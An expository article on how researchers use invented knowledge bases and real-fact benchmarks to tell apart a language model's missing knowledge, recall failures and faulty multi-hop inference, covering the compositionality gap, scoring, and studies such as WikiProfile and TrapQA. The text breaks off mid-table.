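# Using synthetic or fictional knowledge bases to separate ignorance from faulty reasoning

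## Language models, stored facts and invented knowledge bases

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer many factual questions because its training text contained the facts. An invented knowledge base is a consistent set of made-up facts about people, places or events, which an experimenter generates to test such a model. The experimenter has the full list of facts and can compute every correct answer. Researchers use these sets to find out why a model answers wrongly, especially whether it lacks a fact or reasons badly with facts it has.

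Ignorance and faulty reasoning are hard to tell apart when questions are about real facts. *MemDuet* (2026) describes a question-answering system that takes notes as it works through long collections of documents. In one recorded failure, the system had to find the birth date of the author of the novel behind *Here We Go Round the Mulberry Bush*. The novelist is Hunter Davies, but the system recorded the film's director, Clive Donner, as the author in its notes, along with Donner's date of birth, 21 January 1926.

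That date alone could have several explanations. The system may never have encountered the fact that Davies wrote the novel, or it may have had the fact and failed to retrieve it. It may also have had all the facts and combined the wrong two, or misread the question and looked for the maker of the film. Here the notes explain much of the error. The system had not yet identified the novelist when it reached Donner's birth date. It filled the gap with Donner, and a later rewrite of the notes kept the mistake. A model that answers directly from its own network leaves no such notes.

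### Where a model's facts come from

Most of the facts a language model stores come from pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token a little better. Facts get stored because they improve these predictions. For example, a link between France and Paris helps the model predict how a sentence about the French capital will end.

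A model's stored knowledge is the facts it can draw on from its weights. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from memorising a sentence. A model that can only reproduce the words "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised a string, and it has knowledge only if it can use the fact in other wordings. To test for knowledge, they trained small models on biographies of invented people, held back some of the sentence patterns for each person, and measured whether the model could predict that person's details in the held-back patterns.

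Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen body of text. Developers mostly use it to shape how a model behaves, but it can also add facts. In the small models that Zucchet and colleagues studied, however, training on new individuals quickly corrupted what the network had stored about earlier ones.

The remaining source is the prompt, which supplies facts in context. The model can use whatever the user writes there, but its weights do not change, so it loses access to those facts once the text is removed. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for documents that seem relevant to the question and pastes them into the prompt before the model answers.

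In practice, a model may combine retrieved text with stored knowledge or guesses. *ComposeRAG* (2025) describes a question about the birth date of the editor of *The Texas Ranger*, a magazine. The retrieved documents did not identify the editor, so the model supplied a name from its stored knowledge and gave that person's date of birth. Another question asked for the father of Carlo Rim, who directed the film *Les Truands*. The retrieved documents did not name the father, but one gave Rim's real name, Jean Marius Richard. The model answered "Marius Richard", apparently deriving the father's name from the son's. Marking these answers only as right or wrong would not show that the first relied on stored knowledge and the second on a guess.

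### Hops, bridges and written steps

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, write a fact as a triplet: an entity, a relation, and a second entity. Two triplets join when the second begins where the first ends:

- (*Imagine*, performer, John Lennon)
- (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

Each triplet is one hop, so "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" is a two-hop question. Its bridge entity is John Lennon, whom the question never names. Once the bridge entity is known, only a one-hop question remains. In an example from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is equivalent to asking for the mother of Stevie Wonder.

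A wrong answer sometimes shows how far along the chain a model got. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions. A typical error was to name the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

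A model can also write out its intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. In an example from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), the model first writes that John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and can then refer to his name in its own text when it identifies his spouse. A model that must answer immediately has to find the bridge, here Lennon, and use it inside the network. This unwritten reasoning is much harder than reasoning with written steps.

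Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tests latent reasoning with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, correctly added the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death 128 times out of 128. When asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, it failed all 128 times. Euler died at 76 and a cube has six faces, so the answer is element 82, lead. Even a tentative diagnosis of this failure depends on comparing the two carefully matched questions. The first shows that Euler's age is in the weights and available for addition, and it would be odd if a model of that size didn't know element 82, so the trouble probably lies in getting from the sum to the name without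 writing the sum down.

### Scoring an answer

Two scores recur in the experiments, and both took their usual form in *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 reading questions. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, once the scorer has dropped punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then

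$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*BOS Summary* (2026) still scores answers this way. In one *SQuAD* example, a person answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough". The exact match score is zero. After "the" is removed, both words of the answer appear in the reference (P = 1) and two of the reference's four words appear in the answer (R = 1/2), so F1 is 2/3. Harmless differences like this explain why human readers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1.

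Wrong answers can also get partial credit. "King Edward VII" for "King Edward VIII" shares two words out of three and also scores 2/3, though it names a different king. Tests with invented facts can avoid this problem by using only one-word answers, as Balesni and colleagues did with their fictional people and cities.

### Why a correct answer is ambiguous too

A model can correctly answer "Yoko Ono" to the question about *Imagine* without first identifying John Lennon. Some document in the training text may have stated the combined fact outright, and the model may have memorised it, even though the tester assumes it joined two separate facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that filtering a whole pretraining corpus for such documents is notoriously difficult, so this possibility is hard to exclude.

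Testers can catch cruder shortcuts. Biran and colleagues gave the model two shortened versions of each question, such as "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of *Imagine* is", and discarded the question if either version produced the correct answer, in this case "Yoko Ono". This removes questions the model can answer by guessing a famous name or loosely associating the song with Ono. But a question can still pass the filter if the model memorised the combined fact whole, since it may need the full wording to recall that fact.

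Models can answer some questions from memory even in tests designed to make them read. *MuSiQue*, a set of multi-hop questions from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying documents, but *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26% F1 on it without them. One-hop questions have the same weakness. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) remarks that when a model with access to documents gives Mozart's date of birth, nobody can tell whether it deduced, retrieved or recalled the date.

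### A world of three people

The remedy is to ask about people whom no document mentions. Here is an invented knowledge base with three people and five facts:

1. Mira Quist's spouse is Tam Brask.
2. Tam Brask's birthplace is Pellick.
3. Tam Brask's teacher is Ilse Corrow.
4. Ilse Corrow's birthplace is Dunvarra.
5. Mira Quist's birthplace is Ostrey.

The question "What is the birthplace of Mira Quist's spouse?" takes two facts to answer. Fact 1 gives the spouse, Tam Brask, who is the bridge entity, and Fact 2 gives Tam Brask's birthplace, Pellick. No other fact bears on the question, so Pellick is the only correct answer, and a short program could derive it. No pretraining text contains the answer or either of the two facts.

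The wrong answers can also hint at where the reasoning failed. "Tam Brask" stops at the bridge entity, like "Denmark" above. "Ostrey" is Mira Quist's own birthplace, which suggests that the model skipped the first hop, and "Dunvarra" belongs to the wrong person. These answers aren't proof, because a blind guess among the three towns would pick each one a third of the time. This is one reason real experiments use far larger worlds. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) draws its bridge entities from 100,000 invented individuals.

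Invented names make knowledge about particular entities useless, but a reader may still need other knowledge. Suppose the question is who Tam Brask's spouse is. The answer isn't on the list, and it follows from fact 1 only if the reader assumes that marriage is mutual. Gu and colleagues call this kind of knowledge domain-general, because it isn't about any named person or place, and distinguish it from factual knowledge, which is about particular entities.

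An experimenter can use the five facts in two ways. The first is to put them in the prompt above the question. A wrong answer then cannot result from a missing fact, but the model may still misread the text, overlook a sentence in a long prompt, or combine the wrong facts.

The second method is to train the facts into the weights and ask the question with nothing else in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues did this with facts about fictional couples, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned models on the single facts, each in 30 different wordings, and for some couples left the question that combines the two facts out of training. Real facts would work badly here. As *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) explains, a model may already have seen most of them in pretraining, so the experimenter could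 not tell which were new to it.

Including a fact in the training data gives a weaker guarantee that the model has it available than including it in the prompt, because the model may not have retained it in usable form. The experimenter therefore has to test each fact separately before attributing a wrong answer to a failure to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, the models could name an invented person's friend and, when asked separately, give that friend's birthday, but in most settings they rarely answered correctly when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

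### History: toy worlds and anonymous news

The approach is older than today's language models. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) published 20 toy tasks, known as bAbI, generated from a small simulated world much like a text adventure game. Characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and the simulation supplies the true answers. In an example from the second task, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the system must combine these two facts to answer where the football is. The tasks used about 150 words, and each typically had four characters, six locations and three objects. They were designed so that success or failure on a task would show unequivocally what a system could do. Researchers still use them. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) builds on the tasks but notes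 that the small number of words and entities may limit how far results generalise.

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, doubted that closed artificial worlds could capture the richness and noise of real language, so they used real news. They turned the summary points of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles into about a million fill-in-the-blank questions. Some of these could be answered without the article. For example, a language model trained on the newspaper's text could fill in "cancer" in a headline about a bra that helps to "beat breast X". To prevent this, they replaced every name with a marker, such as "ent212" for Jeremy Clarkson and "ent381" for the BBC, and reshuffled the markers each time a system loaded the example, so that knowing about Clarkson would not help. The questions still required less reading comprehension than the design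 suggested. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, reached 73.6% and 76.6% on the two parts of the dataset with simple systems, and believed these scores were close to the highest achievable.

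## Missing knowledge, failed recall and faulty inference

Replacing real names keeps a model from answering out of memory, but it does not explain the wrong answers that remain. To explain them, an experimenter needs a definition of each kind of error and an observation that would reveal it. The definitions are:

- Missing knowledge: neither the weights nor the prompt contains a fact that the question requires.
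- Recall failure: the weights contain the fact, but the question does not bring it out.
- Faulty inference: the model has every fact it needs available and still draws the wrong conclusion.

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most leading models, and methods for finding a particular fact inside a network remain disputed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore rely on behaviour alone. They say that a model encodes a fact if its weights hold the fact at all, and their test for this is lenient. They show the model the passage that led up to the fact in its source and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. The model answers each task q eight times, and g(q) is the share of its gradable answers that are correct. The model encodes fact f if it passes at least one of these tasks, which make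 up the set E:

$$\exists\, q \in E_f:\; g(q) > 0.5$$

Their test for knowing a fact is much stricter. The set Q contains four questions without the passage, and the model must pass them all:

$$\forall\, q \in Q_f:\; g(q) > 0.5$$

Two of the four questions follow the order of the source (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The standards for encoding and knowledge differ deliberately, because one successful reproduction is enough to show that the fact is in the weights, whereas knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. Calderon and colleagues also forbid written reasoning in the encoding test, because a model could otherwise work the fact out from other facts. They apply the scheme to real facts in a benchmark called WikiProfile.

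Neither test involves inference, which takes a further question that combines facts. For facts in the weights, the three errors then leave different patterns:

| Error | Completes the fact in its original passage | Answers a plain question about the fact | Answers the combined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Faulty inference | Yes | Yes | No |

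Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an everyday example of the last row. A user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, though they surely encode the fact that a car wash requires a car. In a larger test, Hu and colleagues described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations when the two names were the only options. Many of the errors persisted even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the decisive facts.

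The distinction can affect whether a change of prompt corrects an error. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, took questions that three models had answered wrongly and added an instruction to be factual and precise. The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors, depending on the model and setting, when the model had reliably given the right answer under another prompt. It corrected at most 3.2% when the model had never given the right answer.

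### Hard cases

If a model can complete a fact in its original sentence but cannot answer a question about it, the definitions above class this as a recall failure. But the weights may hold only a memorised string of words. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) trained models on documents about invented events, such as news articles and blog posts, and separately on bare outlines of the same kind of events. The models memorised the outlines almost perfectly, yet training on outlines improved their question answering least. (There were fewer outlines, so the models also saw each one more often.) A model that had only memorised the text would probably pass the encoding test. "Recall failure" therefore covers both a fact that is hard to reach and a sentence that the model never turned into a usable fact. A better question might help with the first, but the second probably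 needs more varied training text.

A model may also recognise an answer in multiple choice that it cannot produce unaided. Calderon and colleagues found this with reversed questions, and took it as evidence that the weights hold the association in both directions but the model fails to recall it. This is plausible, but multiple-choice accuracy can also improve on facts the model has never seen. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents covering two-thirds of their invented events, then gave it four-option questions. Its accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the events in those documents, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the events left out.

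One of their questions suggests how this can happen. It asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and of the options "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright", only the last is a person. Calderon and colleagues made their wrong options the same type as the right one, so a model could not find the answer this way. In general, a multiple-choice score is evidence of knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the score on comparable facts the model has not encountered.

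Philosophers give different reasons for not counting a lucky guess as knowledge, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of their accounts. For Crispin Sartwell, knowledge is true belief, and a guess is not a belief. For Robert Nozick, as the paper presents him, a guess lacks justification. People who test language models mostly try to rule out lucky guesses by repeating the question. Simhi and colleagues took six answers to each question, the model's most probable answer and five sampled with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six were right and as ignorant if none was. They left out questions with one to five right answers because they regard knowledge as a matter of degree.

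Repeating a question filters out random guesses but not habitual ones. A model that guesses at random among three towns would be right six times in a row only once in 729 attempts, but a model that always guesses the same town would pass whenever that town is correct, which is a third of the time. Shortened questions like those of Biran and colleagues can detect habitual guesses.

Ignorance of a general rule is the hardest case to classify. Suppose the world of Mira Quist also includes the facts that Tam Brask's sister is Wenna and that Wenna's son is Joss, and a model is asked to name Tam Brask's nephew. A model that doesn't know what "nephew" means can repeat both facts and still fail. This error seems better classed as missing knowledge than as faulty inference, even though the model has the facts about each person, because a sentence explaining that a nephew is a sibling's son ought to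 fix it. If the model still fails with that sentence in the prompt, the inference is at fault. The experimenter has to stop adding rules there, because anyone who needed a further rule for applying each rule would never reach a conclusion.

Some definitions of knowledge would erase the boundary between ignorance and faulty inference. Fierro and colleagues formalise Sartwell's account so that a model believes a proposition only if it also believes everything that follows from it. On this definition, a model that cannot conclude that Mira's spouse was born in Pellick does not know, taken together, the facts that Mira's spouse is Tam and that Tam was born in Pellick. Every faulty inference then counts as ignorance. Separating the two requires a weaker definition, under which a model can know two facts without having combined them.

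### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, proposed the usual measure of failure to combine known facts. They asked models of the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities, along with the single-hop questions that made them up. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions the model gets wrong among those whose component facts it answers correctly one by one:

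$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{number with both facts right and the combined answer wrong}}{\text{number with both facts right}}$$

Take 100 two-hop questions. The model knows both facts in 64 cases and answers 32 of the combined questions correctly, none by luck. All 32 successes then fall among the 64, and the 68 errors divide as follows:

- in 36 cases, the model lacks at least one of the facts;
- in 32 cases, it has both facts and still answers wrongly.

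The gap is 32/64, or 50%. Another model with the same raw error of 68% might know both facts in only 40 cases and answer 32 of those correctly. Its gap would be 8/40, or 20%, and it would mainly need more facts. The gap does not show why the first model lacked facts in the other 36 cases. A model that fails a single-hop question may never have stored the fact or may have failed to recall it.

Papers define the gap differently. In the text of *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) define it as a proportion of all examples, which would make it 32% here, but their graphs show it as a proportion of the cases with every hop correct. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, describe it as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. Suppose the model in the example answers 80% of the single-hop questions correctly, and its errors on the two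 hops are independent, so that it has both facts in 64% of cases. The drop from 80% to 32% is then 48 points. A model with the same knowledge and perfect reasoning would still drop 16 points, from 80% to 64%, because the question needs two facts.

Luck also distorts the figure. If the model lacked a fact for 6 of the 32 questions it answered correctly, it succeeded on only 26 of the 64 questions for which it knew the facts, and the gap is 38/64, or 59%. Associations learned in training can also hide failures among those 64. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, checked the celebrity questions of Press and colleagues against a public training corpus. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document, so a model might have linked them without using the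 bridge entity. When Yang and colleagues built their own questions and screened out such cases, models combined known facts about a third as often as on a similar unscreened set.

Khandelwal and Pavlick still found large gaps in more recent models. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion, but it did not shrink between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion model. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) points to the second hop as the bottleneck, citing evidence that larger models get better at finding the bridge entity but hardly better at using it.

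Letting the model write out its reasoning makes far more difference. On the screened questions of Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly combined 7.6% of the fact pairs it knew when it had to answer immediately and 92.8% with chain of thought, so the gap fell from about 92% to 7%. The gap therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and a large gap does not show that the model is incapable of the inference.

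Yu and colleagues object that the gap counts unreliable recall as faulty inference. A model may answer a single-hop question correctly once and miss the same fact a moment later. This is a serious concern because Simhi and colleagues found that models gave wrong answers on 4% to 24% of the facts they had previously given correctly six times out of six, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Gemma-2-9B, for example, correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a "pentahedron", then said "pentagon" after an instruction to be factual.

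Yu and colleagues count an error only if the model meets two conditions. It must state each fact consistently across several paraphrases and answer each component question correctly on its own. Their questions concern the dates and order of historical events, such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first. The paraphrase condition removed 15% to 44% of the cases that the ordinary check would have accepted, and lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model.

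In the worked example, suppose the model's grasp of the facts is unstable in 16 of the 64 cases, and it answered 12 of those 16 wrongly. Excluding them leaves 20 errors in 48 cases, and the gap falls from 50% to 42%. The correction is worth making, but most of the gap remains. Yu and colleagues compared three models that gave between 87% and 90% of the single facts stably. On questions joining two facts, one never failed, another failed 12% of the time and the third failed 47% of the time. Each figure rests on only 17 to 25 questions, though a 47-point difference is unlikely to be noise.

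### From a wrong answer to its cause

Invented facts allow stricter checks than celebrities do, because the experimenter controls where the model could have met them. The diagnosis still works by elimination. It depends on five premises:

1. The facts were absent from the model's earlier training.
2. The model has access to the facts when it answers.
3. The answer follows from the facts, and the model cannot guess it.
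4. The model has the general knowledge that the question requires.
5. Invented names do not themselves make the task harder.

Therefore, a wrong answer is a faulty inference.

A model may already know an invented fact, because a made-up name can coincide with a real one and a published set of invented facts can end up in the training text of later models. The standard control is to ask the questions before supplying the facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o, which had also written their documents, answer every question with and without the relevant document. They kept only the questions it could not answer without the document, and after they also removed duplicates, 3,036 of 7,500 remained. Gu and colleagues built matching worlds with real and invented names, and found that models without documents had F1 scores of about 20 for the real names and nearly zero for the invented ones.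 A score of zero shows only that the model cannot produce the facts, and it might have stored them without being able to recall them. Generating a new world after the model's training has ended is a better guarantee that the model has not seen the facts.

A model can fail to retrieve a fact even when it is in the prompt. Yu and colleagues put invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, and it answered all the component questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases. In the other 129, a wrong answer to the combined question would be weak evidence that the model couldn't combine facts. To check for this, researchers can ask for each fact separately under the same conditions as the combined question, preferably in several wordings. If a search program supplies the documents, the model may also lack a fact because the search missed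 it. Gu and colleagues therefore included a condition in which they gave the model every necessary document, mixed with irrelevant ones to make ten in all.

A question built from two facts doesn't always require both. Deleting facts 4 and 5 from the world of Mira Quist leaves Pellick as the only town in the text, so anyone looking for a town will find it without working out who Mira's spouse is. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports the same weakness in an existing reading test, where 35% of the bridge questions needed only one hop but might have needed two if the irrelevant passages had been more tempting. Experimenters can add such decoys and try shortened questions here too. The premise also fails if the facts support two answers and the answer key lists only one. A program can rule this out by searching the complete list of facts, which is impossible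 for the real world.

The general knowledge that a question relies on needs a separate test. If a model also fails to identify the nephews in a family it knows well, it probably doesn't know what "nephew" means, and the experimenter can put the definition in the prompt. Training on invented facts could also damage what the model knew before. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made 95% of their training examples ordinary web text, and tracked how well the models predicted other web text and the answers to real trivia questions. The models still predicted web text about as well as before. Some got slightly worse at predicting the trivia answers, but the same happened in a comparison run without any invented documents.

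Finally, unfamiliar names could themselves make questions harder. The direct test is to change only the names and see whether the score falls. Gu and colleagues did this, turning Geoffrey Hinton into "Caleb Ardent" and Toronto into "Metrovale", and found that the score did not fall when all the necessary documents were supplied.

A correct answer needs far fewer checks than a wrong one. Suppose the model correctly answers that Mira Quist's spouse was born in Pellick. To credit it with the inference, the experimenter must know that it had no previous exposure to the answer and could not have guessed it. No other checks are needed, because the correct answer shows that the model had access to the facts, could interpret "spouse" and could handle the names.

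Now suppose the model answers "Dunvarra". It may have overlooked a fact, misunderstood a word or confused the names, and the wrong answer alone doesn't rule out any of these. The facts also need to be new to the model, because it might have read about another Tam Brask who was born in Dunvarra. And if the facts don't settle the question, "Dunvarra" may not be an error. Gu and colleagues draw the same contrast between success on an invented task, which demonstrates reasoning, and failure, which could mean either that the chain was too hard or that the model lacked background knowledge it normally uses.

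If, for example, each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 59%. The chance that the two needed for a success both hold would be 81%.

The argument also assumes that the marking is right. Yu and colleagues examined 251 apparent failures that persisted under both of their conditions, and judged that in 28% of them the model's reasoning was substantially correct and the fault was in the scoring or the format of the answer. At that rate, the 59% would fall to about 43%.

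## Tests that use real facts and what they leave uncertain

The main alternative to inventing facts is to use real ones and check that the model knows them. The experimenter asks about each fact separately, keeps the cases in which the model answers correctly, and then asks a question that depends on those facts. This method requires no training, uses familiar names, and works on closed-weight commercial models. It also measures errors about things people want to know. However, the experimenter rarely knows where the facts appeared in the model's training data, how often, or alongside what other information.

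### Facts a model stores but does not recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. A language model extracted facts and wrote ten questions about each. They discarded a fact if any of its questions proved ambiguous, which left 2,150 facts. They tested 13 models on these facts with and without "thinking", their term for any reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They then applied their lenient test for encoding and their strict test for knowledge.

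GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models in the test, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, such models failed to recall 25% to 33% of them (the paper's results section gives 26% to 34%), and with thinking they still failed on 11% to 12%. Small models had encoded fewer of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma3 model had not encoded 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version had not encoded 23%.

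Separating encoding from recall changes the usual explanation of why models do badly on obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages but only 63.3% from the least visited. Plain questions alone would have suggested that the model had never encoded many of the obscure facts.

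The two rules make it easy to count a fact as a recall failure, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model passed each question 92% of the time, independently, it would pass all four only 72% of the time and appear to have a recall failure rate of 28%. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. GPT-5 also missed 17% of its encoded facts when counting only the questions that followed the order of the source. Still, many of these "recall failures" are probably facts that the model can produce in some forms but not others.

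The encoding test could also overstate how many facts a model has stored, because a passage of about 100 words narrows down what can come next. The smallest Gemma model completed only 15% of the facts, so the passage doesn't give the answer away, but a stronger model guesses better from context. Running the same test on passages about invented people would show how many completions a strong model gets right by guessing, since it cannot have stored facts about them.

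Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know directly, at least in models trained to think before answering. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find a stored fact. They concede that working the answer out from related facts would produce some of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may lack the related ones too. But they argue that retrieval is the simpler explanation because each question needs only one fact. That seems right, but an invented knowledge base could settle the question, because the experimenter could leave out every related fact from which the answer might follow.

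### Knowing the facts and still answering wrongly

WikiProfile tests facts one at a time, while the scientist half of TrapQA, by Hu and colleagues, tests whether a model can use facts. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, then adds that this person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. In separate conversations, it also answers two yes-or-no probes, one on whether Einstein received the prize and one on whether Witten did. The correct answer is always yes to one probe and no to the other.

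Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, chose the wrong scientist in 699 of 2,925 questions:

| Probes answered correctly | Right scientist | Wrong scientist | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,809 | 424 | 19% |
| One | 401 | 266 | 40% |
| Neither | 16 | 9 | 36% |

In 60.66% of the errors, the model had answered both probes correctly. Across all eight model settings, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. Hu and colleagues also report that complete ignorance, meaning wrong answers to both probes, accounts for at most 5.50% of the errors in any setting.

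The 5.50% figure understates ignorance. A model that knows nothing and answers "no" to everything gets exactly one probe right, because the right answers to the two probes are opposite. Claude said "no" to both in 489 of the 667 cases where it got exactly one probe right. In all 667, its answers to the probes gave it no basis for choosing between the two scientists. Missing or unrecalled facts could therefore explain up to 275 of its 699 errors, or 39%.

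Guessing could also inflate the 424. But the opposite answers help here. If a model without the facts says "yes" with probability p, whatever the name, then

$$P(\text{both right}) = p(1-p) = P(\text{both wrong})$$

Lucky double passes should therefore be about as common as double failures, and only nine of the errors were double failures. A guesser might instead credit the prize to whichever scientist is more famous. The scientist the extra sentence rules out is the more famous one in 61% of the questions, so guessing this way would raise the expected number of lucky passes from nine to about 14. Either way, in most of the 424 errors Claude could state the deciding facts and still chose the wrong person.

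It is less clear that the inference was at fault. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude's errors fell from 699 to 5, so it can compare two people when it has their details. When it has only the names, the long description may not lead it to recall a fact that it recalls easily when asked directly. By the definitions used here, that is a recall failure, even though Claude answered the probes correctly.

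Hu and colleagues offer a theory of these errors. They treat each answer as the end of a path, made up of a cue in the prompt, k, and an association that the model retrieves for it, t. Let π(k, t) be how common that pair was in the training text, with s marking the tempting shortcut and an asterisk the correct path. Their first theorem then implies, roughly, that

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi(k_s, t_s)}{\pi(k^*, t^*)}$$

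A shortcut that was more common in training would beat the correct path. But the theorem assumes (Assumption 3.1) that once the prompt has named the two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between them, even though the sentence about the Nobel Prize is there to shift it. If that sentence cannot do so, the more common association wins more or less by assumption, and the theorem explains little about why a model would ignore the sentence.

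They also give a looser version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to a factor of B. The shortcut is then sure to outweigh the correct path only if it was more than B² times as common in training. This assumption is more believable, but nobody knows B or the training frequencies for the commercial models tested.

Fame was the closest proxy for frequency in the training text that Hu and colleagues could measure, and its effect was the opposite of what a preference for frequent names would predict. Claude erred on 17.4% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two and on 34.2% when not, and the direction was the same in all eight settings. Hu and colleagues infer that the shortcut must be a specific association, such as one between a person and an award, rather than fame in general. That may be right, but testing it would require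 counts from training text that the developers keep private, whereas an experimenter who trains a model on invented scientists can choose those counts.

Yu and colleagues look for the same kind of failure in longer combinations. Their main test combines the dates of 79 historical events into 390 questions that each need between 2 and 11 facts. The models answer from stored knowledge. Among questions whose facts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct knew stably, it failed 12% of those that needed two facts, 70% of those that needed four and 81% of those that needed eight. Part of that rise is expected even if no single step becomes harder, because a model that places each event correctly 90% of the time will get all eight right only 43% of the time.

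Much of the failure also depends on having to answer quickly. Qwen3-8B, another small model, corrected 23 of 32 such failures when it could write out long reasoning first, so the facts and some way of combining them were evidently available in those cases.

The synthetic part of the study is much smaller. Yu and colleagues put invented facts in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they kept this test out of the main results because no model could know those facts from training. In the 36 cases where the model answered every component question, it got 28 of the combined questions wrong (78%). The paper reports 88.9%, which does not match its own breakdown. Yu and colleagues conclude from the result that retrieval is not the main explanation for the failures on real dates, but the result supports this only weakly because it covers one small model and quite different tasks.

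They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to combined questions. Failures on questions with four facts fell from 70% to about 25%, while its knowledge of the single facts hardly changed, which suggests that only its ability to combine facts improved. However, the models seem to have been trained on the test questions, so they may have memorised answers. The first run used 120 training questions with two or four facts, and the benchmark contains exactly 120 such questions. Larger runs used 210 and 300, which also match the benchmark's totals for the depths they covered. Questions with six facts provide safer evidence of improvement because the first run left them out. Failures on these fell from 79% to 60%.

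### Supplying the missing fact

If a model made an error because it lacked a fact, giving it the fact should correct the answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, use this to look for the cause of errors in a benchmark called TRACK, which has 500 questions about chains of facts from Wikidata, 500 programming problems and 500 mathematics problems. They split each problem into the facts it needs and ask the model about each fact ten times. A fact counts as unknown if the correct answer is not the most frequent one. They then pose the whole problem twice, once alone and once with the unknown facts in the prompt.

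The table gives the percentage of correct final answers without and with those facts:

| Model | Wikidata chains | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
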